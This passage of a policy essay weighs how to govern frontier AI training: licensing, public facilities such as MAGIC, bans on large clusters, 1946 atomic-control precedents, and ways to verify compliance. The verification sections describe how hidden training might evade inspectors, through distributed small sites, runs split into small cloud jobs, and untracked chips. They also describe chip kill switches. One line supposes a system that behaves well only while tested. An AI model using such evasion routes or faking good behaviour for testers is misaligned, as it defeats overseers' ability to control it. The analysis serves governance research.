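| Who tests the models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies, or testers they license |
| What the government can block | Release or use | Release or training |
| How it does so | It must persuade a federal court | An agency decides through a defined procedure |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides those on frontier AI | Mostly leaves states free to be stricter |

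The draft would have the court consider how a ban might hurt the developer, its users and the public, but Hashim points out that it did not require the court to weigh the harm of releasing the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the laboratories could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

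凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports that Amodei later accepted that the draft's override of state law was too broad and that his company should not have presented it as a complete bill. He says Anthropic will support the elements in his essay. The episode is evidence for both sides, because a company known for caution wrote itself lenient rules, but outside critics spotted them within days and the company shifted its position.

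A strict law can also become weaker in practice. The regulator would need the companies' data to understand their models and would hire many of its experts from them. Bostrom, who favours private ownership, describes how American defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically useful districts. He also thinks AI may move too fast for ordinary rule-making, so officials might have to work inside the company. Examiners were already working inside Citigroup before the government rescued it in 2008, and they still weren't strict enough.

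Public ownership wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the agency in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. A government that owns the only large cluster has the same conflict, and it has no separate company to punish. Licensing at least keeps the operator and the inspector apart. Paying evaluators from a levy that the regulator collects would strengthen that separation, as would leaving states free to pass stricter laws.

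### Racing under a licence

Licensed companies would still be rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Anthropic then adopted a 14-day wait, although he recommends at least 60 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from investors. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment that may be extended, and Anthropic has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) quotes him calling that delay very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With leads that short, a company that waited 90 days alone might lose its whole lead.

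The best reply to the charge that licensed companies must race is that a law making them all wait 90 days would put none of them behind another. This reply covers any rule that a regulator can check, but companies would still compete over everything the rules left out. If the agency tested for skill with biological weapons and missed some other danger, competition would push developers toward that danger. A single public project would have less reason to hurry past a warning sign that the law didn't cover.

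OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal the day Amodei published his. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want laboratories to prove their safeguards before each further step. According to Parekh, their proposal includes no role for government and no means of enforcement, so each company would have to trust the others.

Neither American licences nor an American public facility would bind Chinese laboratories. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well. Chinese developers train some of their models on the outputs of American models, and may also steal the models themselves, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. How much this would slow them depends on how much they rely on copying.

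### Private profit and public risk

Shareholders collect the profit from a successful training run, but everyone bears the damage from a catastrophic one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has a 99 per cent chance of earning $100 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, about five times the expected profit. A company worth $1.4 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $14 billion, which makes the run worthwhile for the company despite the expected harm to the public.

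Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability rather than an approval regime. Lawsuits work well for harms a company can afford to pay for, but they cannot fully deter larger ones, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation, so that obeying the law would not protect a careless company in court. A regulator that can refuse a run beforehand can take the whole $500 billion into account.

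Supporters of public facilities would rather remove the profit motive. That would reduce the commercial pressure to rush, but officials can also gain prestige or a military lead from a dangerous run without paying for the damage. Citizens of other countries would bear the risk in either case. Shares might give some of them a small vote in the company, but an American regulator would not be accountable to any of them.

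## No large clusters for anyone

If neither private owners nor public officials would pay for the worst damage a training run could do, one response is to ban such runs for everyone, including governments. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would do this.

### The dilemma

One reader who replied online to Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, which had no express exception for MAGIC, thought that adding one would be a serious mistake. The reader starts from the reason for having a cap at all, which is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If that is so, a system that escapes control is just as dangerous whether OpenAI, the US military or an international organisation built it. An exception then fails wherever states put the threshold:

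- If the threshold is so high that nobody can be sure a run above it is safe, MAGIC cannot be sure either and should not cross it.
- If the threshold is so low that crossing it is clearly harmless, governments will want to cross it for critical projects of their own.

The reader also argues that people can accept a rule against anyone building something that might kill everyone, but are less likely to accept that the same thing is fine in the hands of a more responsible group.

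This argument depends heavily on the word "sure". GPT-4 went far over MAGIC's limit without causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows at what size the serious danger begins. Over a wide range of sizes, nobody knows whether a run is safe, and the outcome may depend on how the operator behaves. The claim that the operator makes no difference therefore needs a separate defence.

### Whether a careful operator lowers the risk

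In biology, it does matter who runs a laboratory. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, an article in favour of MAGIC, compares it to the high-security laboratories that are the only places allowed to handle certain lethal pathogens. Most drug research happens elsewhere, as most AI research would happen outside MAGIC. But biologists know how a virus spreads and can design filters and suits to stop it. Nobody has comparable precautions for an AI system more capable than the people guarding it. Even well-understood precautions sometimes fail. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, worked in the Birmingham medical school where a laboratory was studying the virus.

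Supporters of a single facility can argue that, with no rival to beat, it would stop before building anything it could not contain. This willingness to stop helps if the danger grows gradually, because the operator could notice a warning sign, halt the run and spend a year studying it. It would help much less if a system became dangerous in one jump, or behaved well only while people were testing it. Nobody yet has the evidence to say which is more likely.

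In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes that some of those preparing the first atomic test worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. AI scientists, he says, can offer no such reassurance about superintelligence. Like a public AI facility, the Manhattan Project was a single public operator that could have stopped, and the calculation gave it a reason to continue. A public AI facility would have no result as definite to help it decide when to stop.

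A ban on everyone would also remove the race. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied "I think so", according to a newsletter quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Avoiding the race is therefore a reason to prefer a public facility to licensed companies, but not a reason to prefer it to a ban without exceptions.

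### Whether safety research needs larger models

A total ban might also stop the research that could make it unnecessary. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, describes the argument that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

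Dean Ball, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objected to the word "until" in the statement. He said he would have kept quiet if it had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he could not see how research would continue if developers had to prove a system safe first. According to Marketing AI Institute, a company that teaches marketers about AI, he argued that enforcing such a ban would require a "sanctioned venue and institution" for building superintelligence. He thinks that would be the worst possible way to build it, because it would give the technology to governments that already have armies and police.

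So Ball thinks that a ban with an end date leads to something like MAGIC, and he rejects both. Supporters of the statement could avoid his conclusion if researchers could show that a system was safe before anyone built it. Mowshowitz reports one reply to Ball along these lines, though he doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Nobody has a theory of AI models as good as the theory of steel that lets engineers work out whether a bridge will stand.

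Researchers could also learn a great deal from existing models. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), Miotti cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand about 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. If so, safety researchers could work for years without anyone training larger models, provided the ban let them keep using existing ones, as the treaty by Scher and colleagues would.

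It is much less clear whether methods that work on today's models would work on stronger ones. Finding out would require training a stronger model, which the ban forbids. An exempt facility could increase model strength in small steps, checking at each one whether its methods still worked. Each step would carry some of the risk that the ban was meant to remove, though how much is unknown.

### Whether an exception helps a ban last

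Governments may be less tempted to break a ban if a lawful facility can work on the new medicines or better defences they want. Miotti cites nuclear non-proliferation as a hopeful precedent, but the 1968 treaty let five states keep their weapons, so it is a precedent for a ban with exceptions. India has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory, which is the resentment the reader of Miotti's draft predicted. Yet almost every other country has joined.

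The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an exception, which lets each member hold up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. A tonne is too little for a war, whereas MAGIC's exception would cover the largest and most dangerous training runs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 exempts no state, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. These cases show that a ban can survive with an exception, but not that the exception is why it survived.

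Some invented numbers show when an exception would be worth its risk. Suppose every run above the threshold has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever carries it out. An open race with 20 such runs would have about an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a single facility that carried out only two would have about 2 per cent. A ban with no exceptions would have no such risk while it lasted, but the race would resume if it collapsed. Let *q* be the chance that a ban without an exception collapses, and *r* the chance that a ban with one does:

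risk without an exception = 18% × *q*

risk with an exception = 18% × *r* + 2% × (1 − *r*)

If *q* is 50 per cent, the first risk is 9 per cent, and the exception makes the world safer only if it brings the chance of collapse below about 44 per cent. If *q* is less than about 11 per cent, the exception does more harm than good even if it prevents every collapse. The calculation leaves out anything useful the facility might discover. It also assumes that the public operator is no more careful than anyone else, so an exception can be worthwhile even if the first half of the dilemma is true. But nobody has a good estimate of *q* or *r*, and the exception might make collapse more likely if the excluded states resented it enough.

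*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty of this kind, notes that governments own the world's nuclear weapons while companies do most AI development. Most governments would therefore be giving up something they do not yet have, which is easier than disarming. It will get harder as their armed forces come to depend on the largest models.

### What Miotti asks for now

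The MAGIC plan that Miotti co-wrote in October 2023 explicitly exempted one public facility. By 2026 he was running ControlAI, a campaign group he founded. In his June essay he calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence, which he describes as fully autonomous AI, vastly more capable than people and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Countries would enforce the ban at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it. The essay contains no compute threshold, no mention of MAGIC and no exception for a public body. Miotti writes that no country has an interest in "any actor, including itself" developing it.

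In September ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill against superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating such systems, and that the government opposes it. Twelve days after the letter's date, Miotti (2026) wrote in TIME, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The article's headline and summary call for a prohibition and do not mention a public facility.

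The exception is explicit in the MAGIC plan and missing from the June essay. That alone does not show that Miotti has changed his mind. He also left it out of his 2023 draft treaty, in the same season he was arguing for MAGIC, and the June essay does not retract the earlier plan. The target has also changed, from training runs above a certain size to systems with a certain level of ability. The phrase "any actor, including itself" would rule out a public project to build superintelligence, but would still allow a public laboratory to train large models well short of that, which is roughly how MAGIC was supposed to begin.

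A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would treat superintelligence and other advanced AI separately, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). It would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, about half of what GPT-4 took, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies with a charter could build advanced AI short of superintelligence.

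Miotti concedes that time is short, because he expects better algorithms and chips to shrink the resources needed for superintelligence, perhaps within a few years, until nobody can monitor them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP today would fit under a limit of 10^24 in a little over six years, so a ban that depends on watching data centres would delay it by only about that long. Someone who wants a public facility can reply that the world should use those years to learn to build such a system safely. Miotti sees the short time as a reason to act soon, and he says no technical solution to the control problem is in sight.

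### Red lines before laboratories

A public laboratory could also divert political effort from a ban, which needs it more. In *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, Charbel Raphael argues that governments should first agree on "red lines", things no developer may do or build, and then set up an inspection agency like the IAEA. This argument assumes that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research, and that catastrophe may be only months or years away, so governments should begin with whatever would stop the danger soonest. Anyone who rejects either assumption has less reason to put the laboratory second.

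Part of Charbel Raphael's case for red lines is that they already have some support. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to define the level of risk they would treat as intolerable. China's premier, Li Qiang, has spoken of a red line that AI development must not cross, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for some form of international oversight. Charbel Raphael thinks the companies' own limits are too weak, citing OpenAI's limit on self-improving AI, so an agreement would have to make them binding. The campaign for red lines asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

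Setting rules before building institutions has precedents. The European Union passed its AI Act before it had defined every technical threshold, and set up an AI Office afterwards to help fill in the details. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no specific cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The nuclear example fits less well because the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the treaty led it to inspect all the nuclear material in most countries.

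An inspection agency would need people who understand the largest models, and most of them work for the companies. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that governments risk relying on companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. He would rather build expertise in many connected institutions than create the single global body that governments proposed exploring in September. A public laboratory that trained its own models could be one of those institutions and supply the agency with inspectors. If so, research capacity is part of enforcement, which weakens the first premise.

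Charbel Raphael's criticism applies mainly to new laboratories that would operate alongside the companies without slowing them down. MAGIC is harder to call a distraction because it includes the ban. Its supporters could agree to the ban first and decide later whether to build a facility and exempt it.

Charbel Raphael would gladly support a pause followed by a merger of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but does not expect one. Raphael argues that the heads of the companies have too much ego, and that even Mistral, a French developer well behind the leaders, would resist joining. Creating a new agency is much easier than merging rivals, and the EU set up its AI Office fairly smoothly. Hassabis's answer at Davos is slightly encouraging, but he was agreeing to a hypothetical pause that all his competitors had already accepted. A binding agreement would have to secure their acceptance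 first, so the merger probably has to wait for the red lines.

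## Whether compliance is easier to check

Governments that agree to limit AI will want to know whether the others are complying, and supporters of exclusive facilities think theirs is the easiest limit to check. If only a few listed public sites may hold a large cluster, any large cluster elsewhere is a violation, whatever its use. Licensing makes many large clusters lawful, so an inspector has to find out what each one is computing, and the same chips can run a chatbot for customers one week and train a forbidden model the next.

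Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than other ways of restricting AI, though it might erode national sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible. The idea that a monopoly is easier to monitor dates from the first year after Hiroshima, when American officials had to decide whether other countries could safely run their own atomic plants.

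### The case against inspection in 1946

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then US under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, describes how they first tried to design a system in which countries would run their own plants and promise not to make bombs, and inspectors would check. After studying this in detail, the consultants agreed unanimously that it could not provide security.

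One reason inspection looked difficult was that peaceful and military work overlap. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, so an inspector would often have to judge a government's intentions. Inspection would also take an enormous amount of labour. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, the type of factory then used to enrich uranium, would need 300 inspectors if a national government ran it. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Industrialists everywhere would resent foreigners prying into their secrets. Able scientists would not want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

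The consultants also thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind and be unable to search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Rivalry made these problems worse, because a government that suspected another of cheating had a good reason to cheat first.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. National laboratories and companies could do the rest. A chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive explains how this would help enforcement. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to prove that a particular mine serves some other purpose. If only the Authority may mine it, the opening of any other mine is a "red light", and other countries can act without waiting to see what happens to the ore.

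The Authority would still have needed inspectors to look for secret mines and plants. The consultants thought the search manageable because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. They admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the Authority was going to supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon. Scientists then believed this was possible, but it wasn't. The whole plan depended on the boundary between safe and dangerous work, which was therefore in the wrong place. An AI agreement that treated some clusters as harmless could be wrong in the same way.

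### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate at the United Nations, presented an altered version in June 1946. He left mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no country could veto.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of steps in Baruch's plan, under which a survey of Soviet uranium would come near the beginning, while the United States would keep making bombs and give them up only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could learn where the uranium was and then abandon the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow held only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to show both immediately.

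The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered that disarmament should come first. He called for a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the next six months.

Soviet leaders had other reasons for refusing. They expected the United States and its friends to dominate any international authority, inspectors could identify targets for a preventive attack, and Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory. Documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible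 or desirable.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune story reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union's atomic bomb test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence analysts.

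Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with more skilful diplomats. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and many American officials did not want to give theirs up. They also describe a conflict between transparency and security. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like an existential threat to the Soviets.

Ownership would not have removed the inspection that the Soviet government feared most, which is a serious difficulty for the ownership argument. An international authority would have known what happened in its own plants, so those sites would have needed less inspection. But someone would still have had to search the Soviet Union for plants the authority did not own, and Stalin objected to that search.

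The failed 1946 negotiation over atomic energy is limited evidence about AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI differs from atomic energy in ways that make control harder, since private companies lead the work, the technology already has great economic value, and outsiders can verify less. But governments now know far more about one another than they did in 1946. A list of large data centres would also reveal less than a map of Soviet uranium would have, because many data centres are hard to hide given their size and power use.

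### Ownership without operation

The consultants wanted the Authority to both own and run the plants. Europe later separated ownership from use. The Euratom treaty of 1957 made the European Atomic Energy Community the owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, but gave whoever lawfully held the material an unlimited right to use and consume it. Power companies therefore run their reactors much as other owners would, and the European Commission still sends inspectors to count the material.

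An AI treaty could copy this by giving an international body legal title to every advanced chip while companies kept the chips in their own data centres. The body might find it easier to confiscate chips after a violation, but it would know no more about what they were computing. The consultants expected the gain to come from having the Authority's own staff operate the facilities.

### What a short list of sites changes

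Licensing also gives inspectors a fairly simple test, because a large cluster without a permit is illegal whatever it is doing. It differs from a rule allowing only public or international facilities mainly in how many lawful clusters exist and how much an inspector has to know about each.

Suppose regulators license 1,000 large clusters to run finished models, and one owner secretly uses a cluster for training. Software can already tell the two kinds of work apart fairly well from power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reports 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training on cooperative clusters. If the software missed 5 per cent of training clusters and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, it would probably flag the guilty cluster, but also about 50 innocent ones. Inspectors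 could visit all 51 sites, or combine the software with other evidence, but each accused company could deny wrongdoing, usually truthfully. An owner who tried to deceive the software would be harder to catch, and nobody has systematically tested how much harder.

These false alarms disappear only if the law bans large private clusters themselves. MAGIC's ban covers only training runs, so Google could keep a large data centre to run its search engine and chatbot, and an inspector would still have to check that it wasn't training anything forbidden. MacAskill's draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" sets no limit on private clusters either. The 1946 argument therefore doesn't fully apply to either scheme, although both are meant to concentrate dangerous training in one project.

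If the ban covered all large AI clusters, every popular chatbot would have to move into the public sites or be split among many small clusters. The ban would also need a rule for supercomputers that model the climate or simulate molecules, which often use the same chips as AI clusters. If these were exempt, inspectors would still have to check what lawful machines were doing.

Like public ownership, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors a short list of sites, but those sites could stay privately owned. Because the treaty would ban large training runs for everyone, inspectors would not have to decide whether an operator had permission for one.

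### Finding undeclared clusters

Every scheme with a cap needs a way to find clusters that nobody has declared. Chips are easier to trace at the factory than uranium was in the ground. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods on the main nuclear export-control list, whereas many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. Belfield would give each new chip a unique number, record it and each change of owner in a register, and send auditors to check a random sample.

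Ansari thinks governments could set up such a register fairly soon. But the chips already in use came with no such paperwork, and Scher and colleagues devote an appendix to ways of finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world's stock at 20.2 million chips, so a register would have to be very accurate. If owners and inspectors lost track of just 0.1 per cent, about 20,000 chips would be missing. At the speeds used earlier for the H100, that is enough for nearly 70 runs of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or one run of 7×10^25. Some missing chips would have burned out or been scrapped without anyone updating the register, and a government hiding a cluster would say the same about its chips.

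Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic puzzle and times the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow this down. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method confirms a chip's location only if its owner cooperates. If a chip is hidden and doesn't respond, inspectors learn that it is missing but not where to look.

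A hidden cluster could also be detected by its building's electricity use and heat. With its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, on 29,000 chips, needs the power supply of a town. Grid operators would notice that demand, and infrared images from above can pick up the waste heat. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period needs only as much power as a few hundred homes. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model that took about 5.8×10^23 FLOP to train. Its training used some 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, and plenty of ordinary commercial buildings use more. Power readings also can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms.

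Finding the cluster is useful only if there is time to do something about it. The consultants of 1946 said that a warning had to come early enough for other countries to act, which for AI means:

time to find the cluster + time to agree on a response + time to stop it < time to finish the run

The three steps would have to fit within 100 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 hidden H100s. The Soviet bomb took four years after Hiroshima and still surprised the Americans. An exclusive facility shortens the second step because governments wouldn't have to argue over whether the cluster was legal, though they might still argue over what to do. Baruch's critics made a similar point about the veto in 1946, when they said a country facing a serious violation would be free to go to war whatever the voting rules were.

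### Checking the work inside

Governments that have closed their companies' clusters will also want to know that the shared facility runs only the jobs its members have approved and that the host country isn't using it for weapons. Checking this would be the easier half of the problem if the operators came from many countries, because they would see the work as it happened. In a national facility, foreigners would see only what the host let them see, and the consultants' complaints about inspection would apply in full.

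Ansari's review covers twenty mechanisms. The ones that matter most for checking an AI agreement vary a great deal in readiness.

| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | People visit and examine the machines | Available now |
| Power monitoring | Shows that a site is using a lot of electricity | Available now, but imprecise |
| Chip register | Records who holds each chip | Needs engineering |
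| Location checks | Show roughly where a cooperating chip is | Software version needs engineering |
| Operation counter on the chip | Shows how much the chip has computed | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Shows which computation produced a model | Needs research |
| Off-switch in the chip | Stops a chip that lacks a valid licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training runs | Blocks a run until several governments sign | Speculative |

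Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature. This gap matters less for a shared site than for a licensed company. Much of the technology is difficult because it must let a company prove something about its model without revealing the model. Members that own the model together have less to hide from one another and could often use simpler methods.

Members could permanently station their own engineers at the site. This would require no new technology, although Ansari warns that inspections take a great deal of labour and that the most demanding kind of AI audit, designed to catch active deception, isn't yet feasible. Engineers also can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them, so they would need access to the software that assigns jobs and enough skill to understand it.

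The site could log every job. One proposed check would repeat part of the training. At intervals, the chips save a copy of the unfinished model and send inspectors a short digital fingerprint of it. The operator later hands over the saved copies and the training data, and inspectors rerun a randomly chosen stretch. If the operator has told the truth, rerunning the training from one saved copy produces the next, and the fingerprints match. Companies resist this because it exposes the model and its data. At a shared facility, inspectors could repeat the work on a separate cluster that all the members trusted.

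Inspectors would also have to check that the log was complete by comparing the recorded work with what the chips could have done. Small gaps matter on a large site, because 1 per cent of a year's time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be enough for about twelve secret runs of 10^24 FLOP.

**Kill switches.** Cutting the power to a building shuts down its chips, but the country that guards the building can turn the power back on. More ambitious designs put the switch in the chip. In one, each chip has thousands of tiny circuits that periodically need a new cryptographic licence, and the chip stops working properly without one. In another, an unlicensed chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed. If several governments had to renew the licence, the host country couldn't keep the site running alone. Ansari notes that researchers have suggested sharing control in this way but have not worked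 out a detailed design. Chip makers would also need years to build the switches into new products.

MacAskill wants six of nine founding countries to agree before anyone can unlock the project's models. The mathematics for this has existed since 1979. The site encrypts the weights and encodes the key as the height at zero of a polynomial curve of degree five. Each country receives a different point on the curve. The polynomial has six unknown coefficients, so any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five reveal nothing about the key.

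Splitting the key protects a model in storage. To run the model, the chips have to unscramble its weights, and whoever controls the machines at that moment might be able to copy the weights. Some chips can keep data hidden even from their owner. But a large model needs many chips, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that this protection did not yet work across several. Splitting the key would therefore stop a member from secretly starting a stored model, but would do much less to restrain a host that had seized a running one.

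All the electronic checks depend on nobody having compromised the chips. Ansari thinks it is impractical, even for a government, to tamper with thousands of finished chips one at a time. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture would be much more dangerous, because it would appear in every chip of that type. Members that did not make the chips would have to trust the countries that did, or cut samples open to inspect them.

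MAGIC's secrecy would bring back some of the difficulty of checking compliance that sharing a facility removes. Most member governments would have no citizens among the few people admitted to its most advanced research. They would need the same kind of technical proof that a regulator needs from a company, which nobody can yet supply.

### Training spread over small sites

A cap on clusters assumes that chips have to sit close together to train a large model, which is becoming less true. In ordinary training the chips exchange data constantly, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, was trained by combining results only once every 38 minutes, which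 makes the traffic hard to recognise from outside. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can work at that scale.

A group might be able to complete a forbidden training run by combining clusters that are each small enough to be legal. If combining them caused no loss of efficiency, completing a forbidden run in 100 days would take 19 clusters of the largest permitted size under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, 29 under Miotti's *A Narrow Path* and 3 under Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

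Scher and colleagues would count clusters that work on one job as a single cluster, so the combination would be illegal, but an inspector would still have to discover it. Nineteen small offices with two servers each would look like nineteen small businesses. Under the other two plans, the clusters would be large enough to need licences, which would give a regulator a place to start looking.

The networking limits on chips that Sastry and colleagues describe would block some of this. Ansari rates them as speculative and doubts that they would work for long, since one line of research has cut the connection speed needed for large-scale training a hundredfold. Evaders could also rent from several cloud companies. One analysis that Ansari cites shows how BLOOM's training could be disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Cloud companies might notice the pattern if they compared records, but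 they don't currently share them.

A public monopoly has no special advantage here, because the work takes place on machines that the law permits, and inspectors still have to determine what each one is for.

Inference clusters create a similar problem wherever they remain legal. During reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time producing answers, which looks like ordinary use. Ansari expects training and ordinary use to become harder to tell apart. Improving an existing model with further training also typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute originally used to train it. A ban on private inference clusters would avoid this problem outside an exclusive facility, but the facility's own inference clusters would then be enormous, and the members' staff would have to watch them as closely as the training machines.

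### Falling compute needs

The earlier sections assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho and others, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. The time before an ability fits under a lower limit is:

years = log(compute needed now ÷ lower limit) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

For an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the two rates give:

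| Compute needed | What it corresponds to | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 2,900 H100s for 100 days | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | MAGIC's limit, or about 290 H100s for 100 days | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 5.5×10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s for 100 days | 6.8 years | 4.2 years |

At the faster rate, an ability that now needs 29,000 chips would fit within MAGIC's limit in a little over two and a half years. In just over four years, anyone with a cluster too small to be monitored under Scher and colleagues' proposal could reproduce it in 100 days.

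The hardware that might help check compliance would arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that counters and licences built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. By then, it would be possible to reach the ability under even the strictest cap at the faster rate, and perhaps at the slower one. China may also be making more of its own chips by then, and would have no obligation to include the counters.

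These projections probably overstate how fast outsiders would improve under a ban. Researchers achieved the sixfold rate in an open industry, with huge clusters for experiments and many companies copying one another. If only one facility could run large experiments and it kept its methods secret, outsiders would improve more slowly, though any estimate of how much more slowly is a guess. If the ban left researchers free to publish, most of this slowdown would disappear.

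A public facility could also use the better methods on its own, much larger clusters and stay ahead of everyone else. That helps if the main danger comes from whoever has the most capable system. It helps less with an ability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, such as designing a pathogen, because a terrorist doesn't need the best model to do it.

The consultants foresaw this difficulty. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants thought this would quite probably always be true of such plants, but warned that it was "not a law of nature". Later, gas centrifuges did the same job with a few per cent of the electricity. Iran was building an undeclared centrifuge plant at Natanz when an opposition group revealed it in 2002. The consultants wanted the Authority to do research as well as policing, partly so that the people preventing atomic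 war would be the first to know about such advances.

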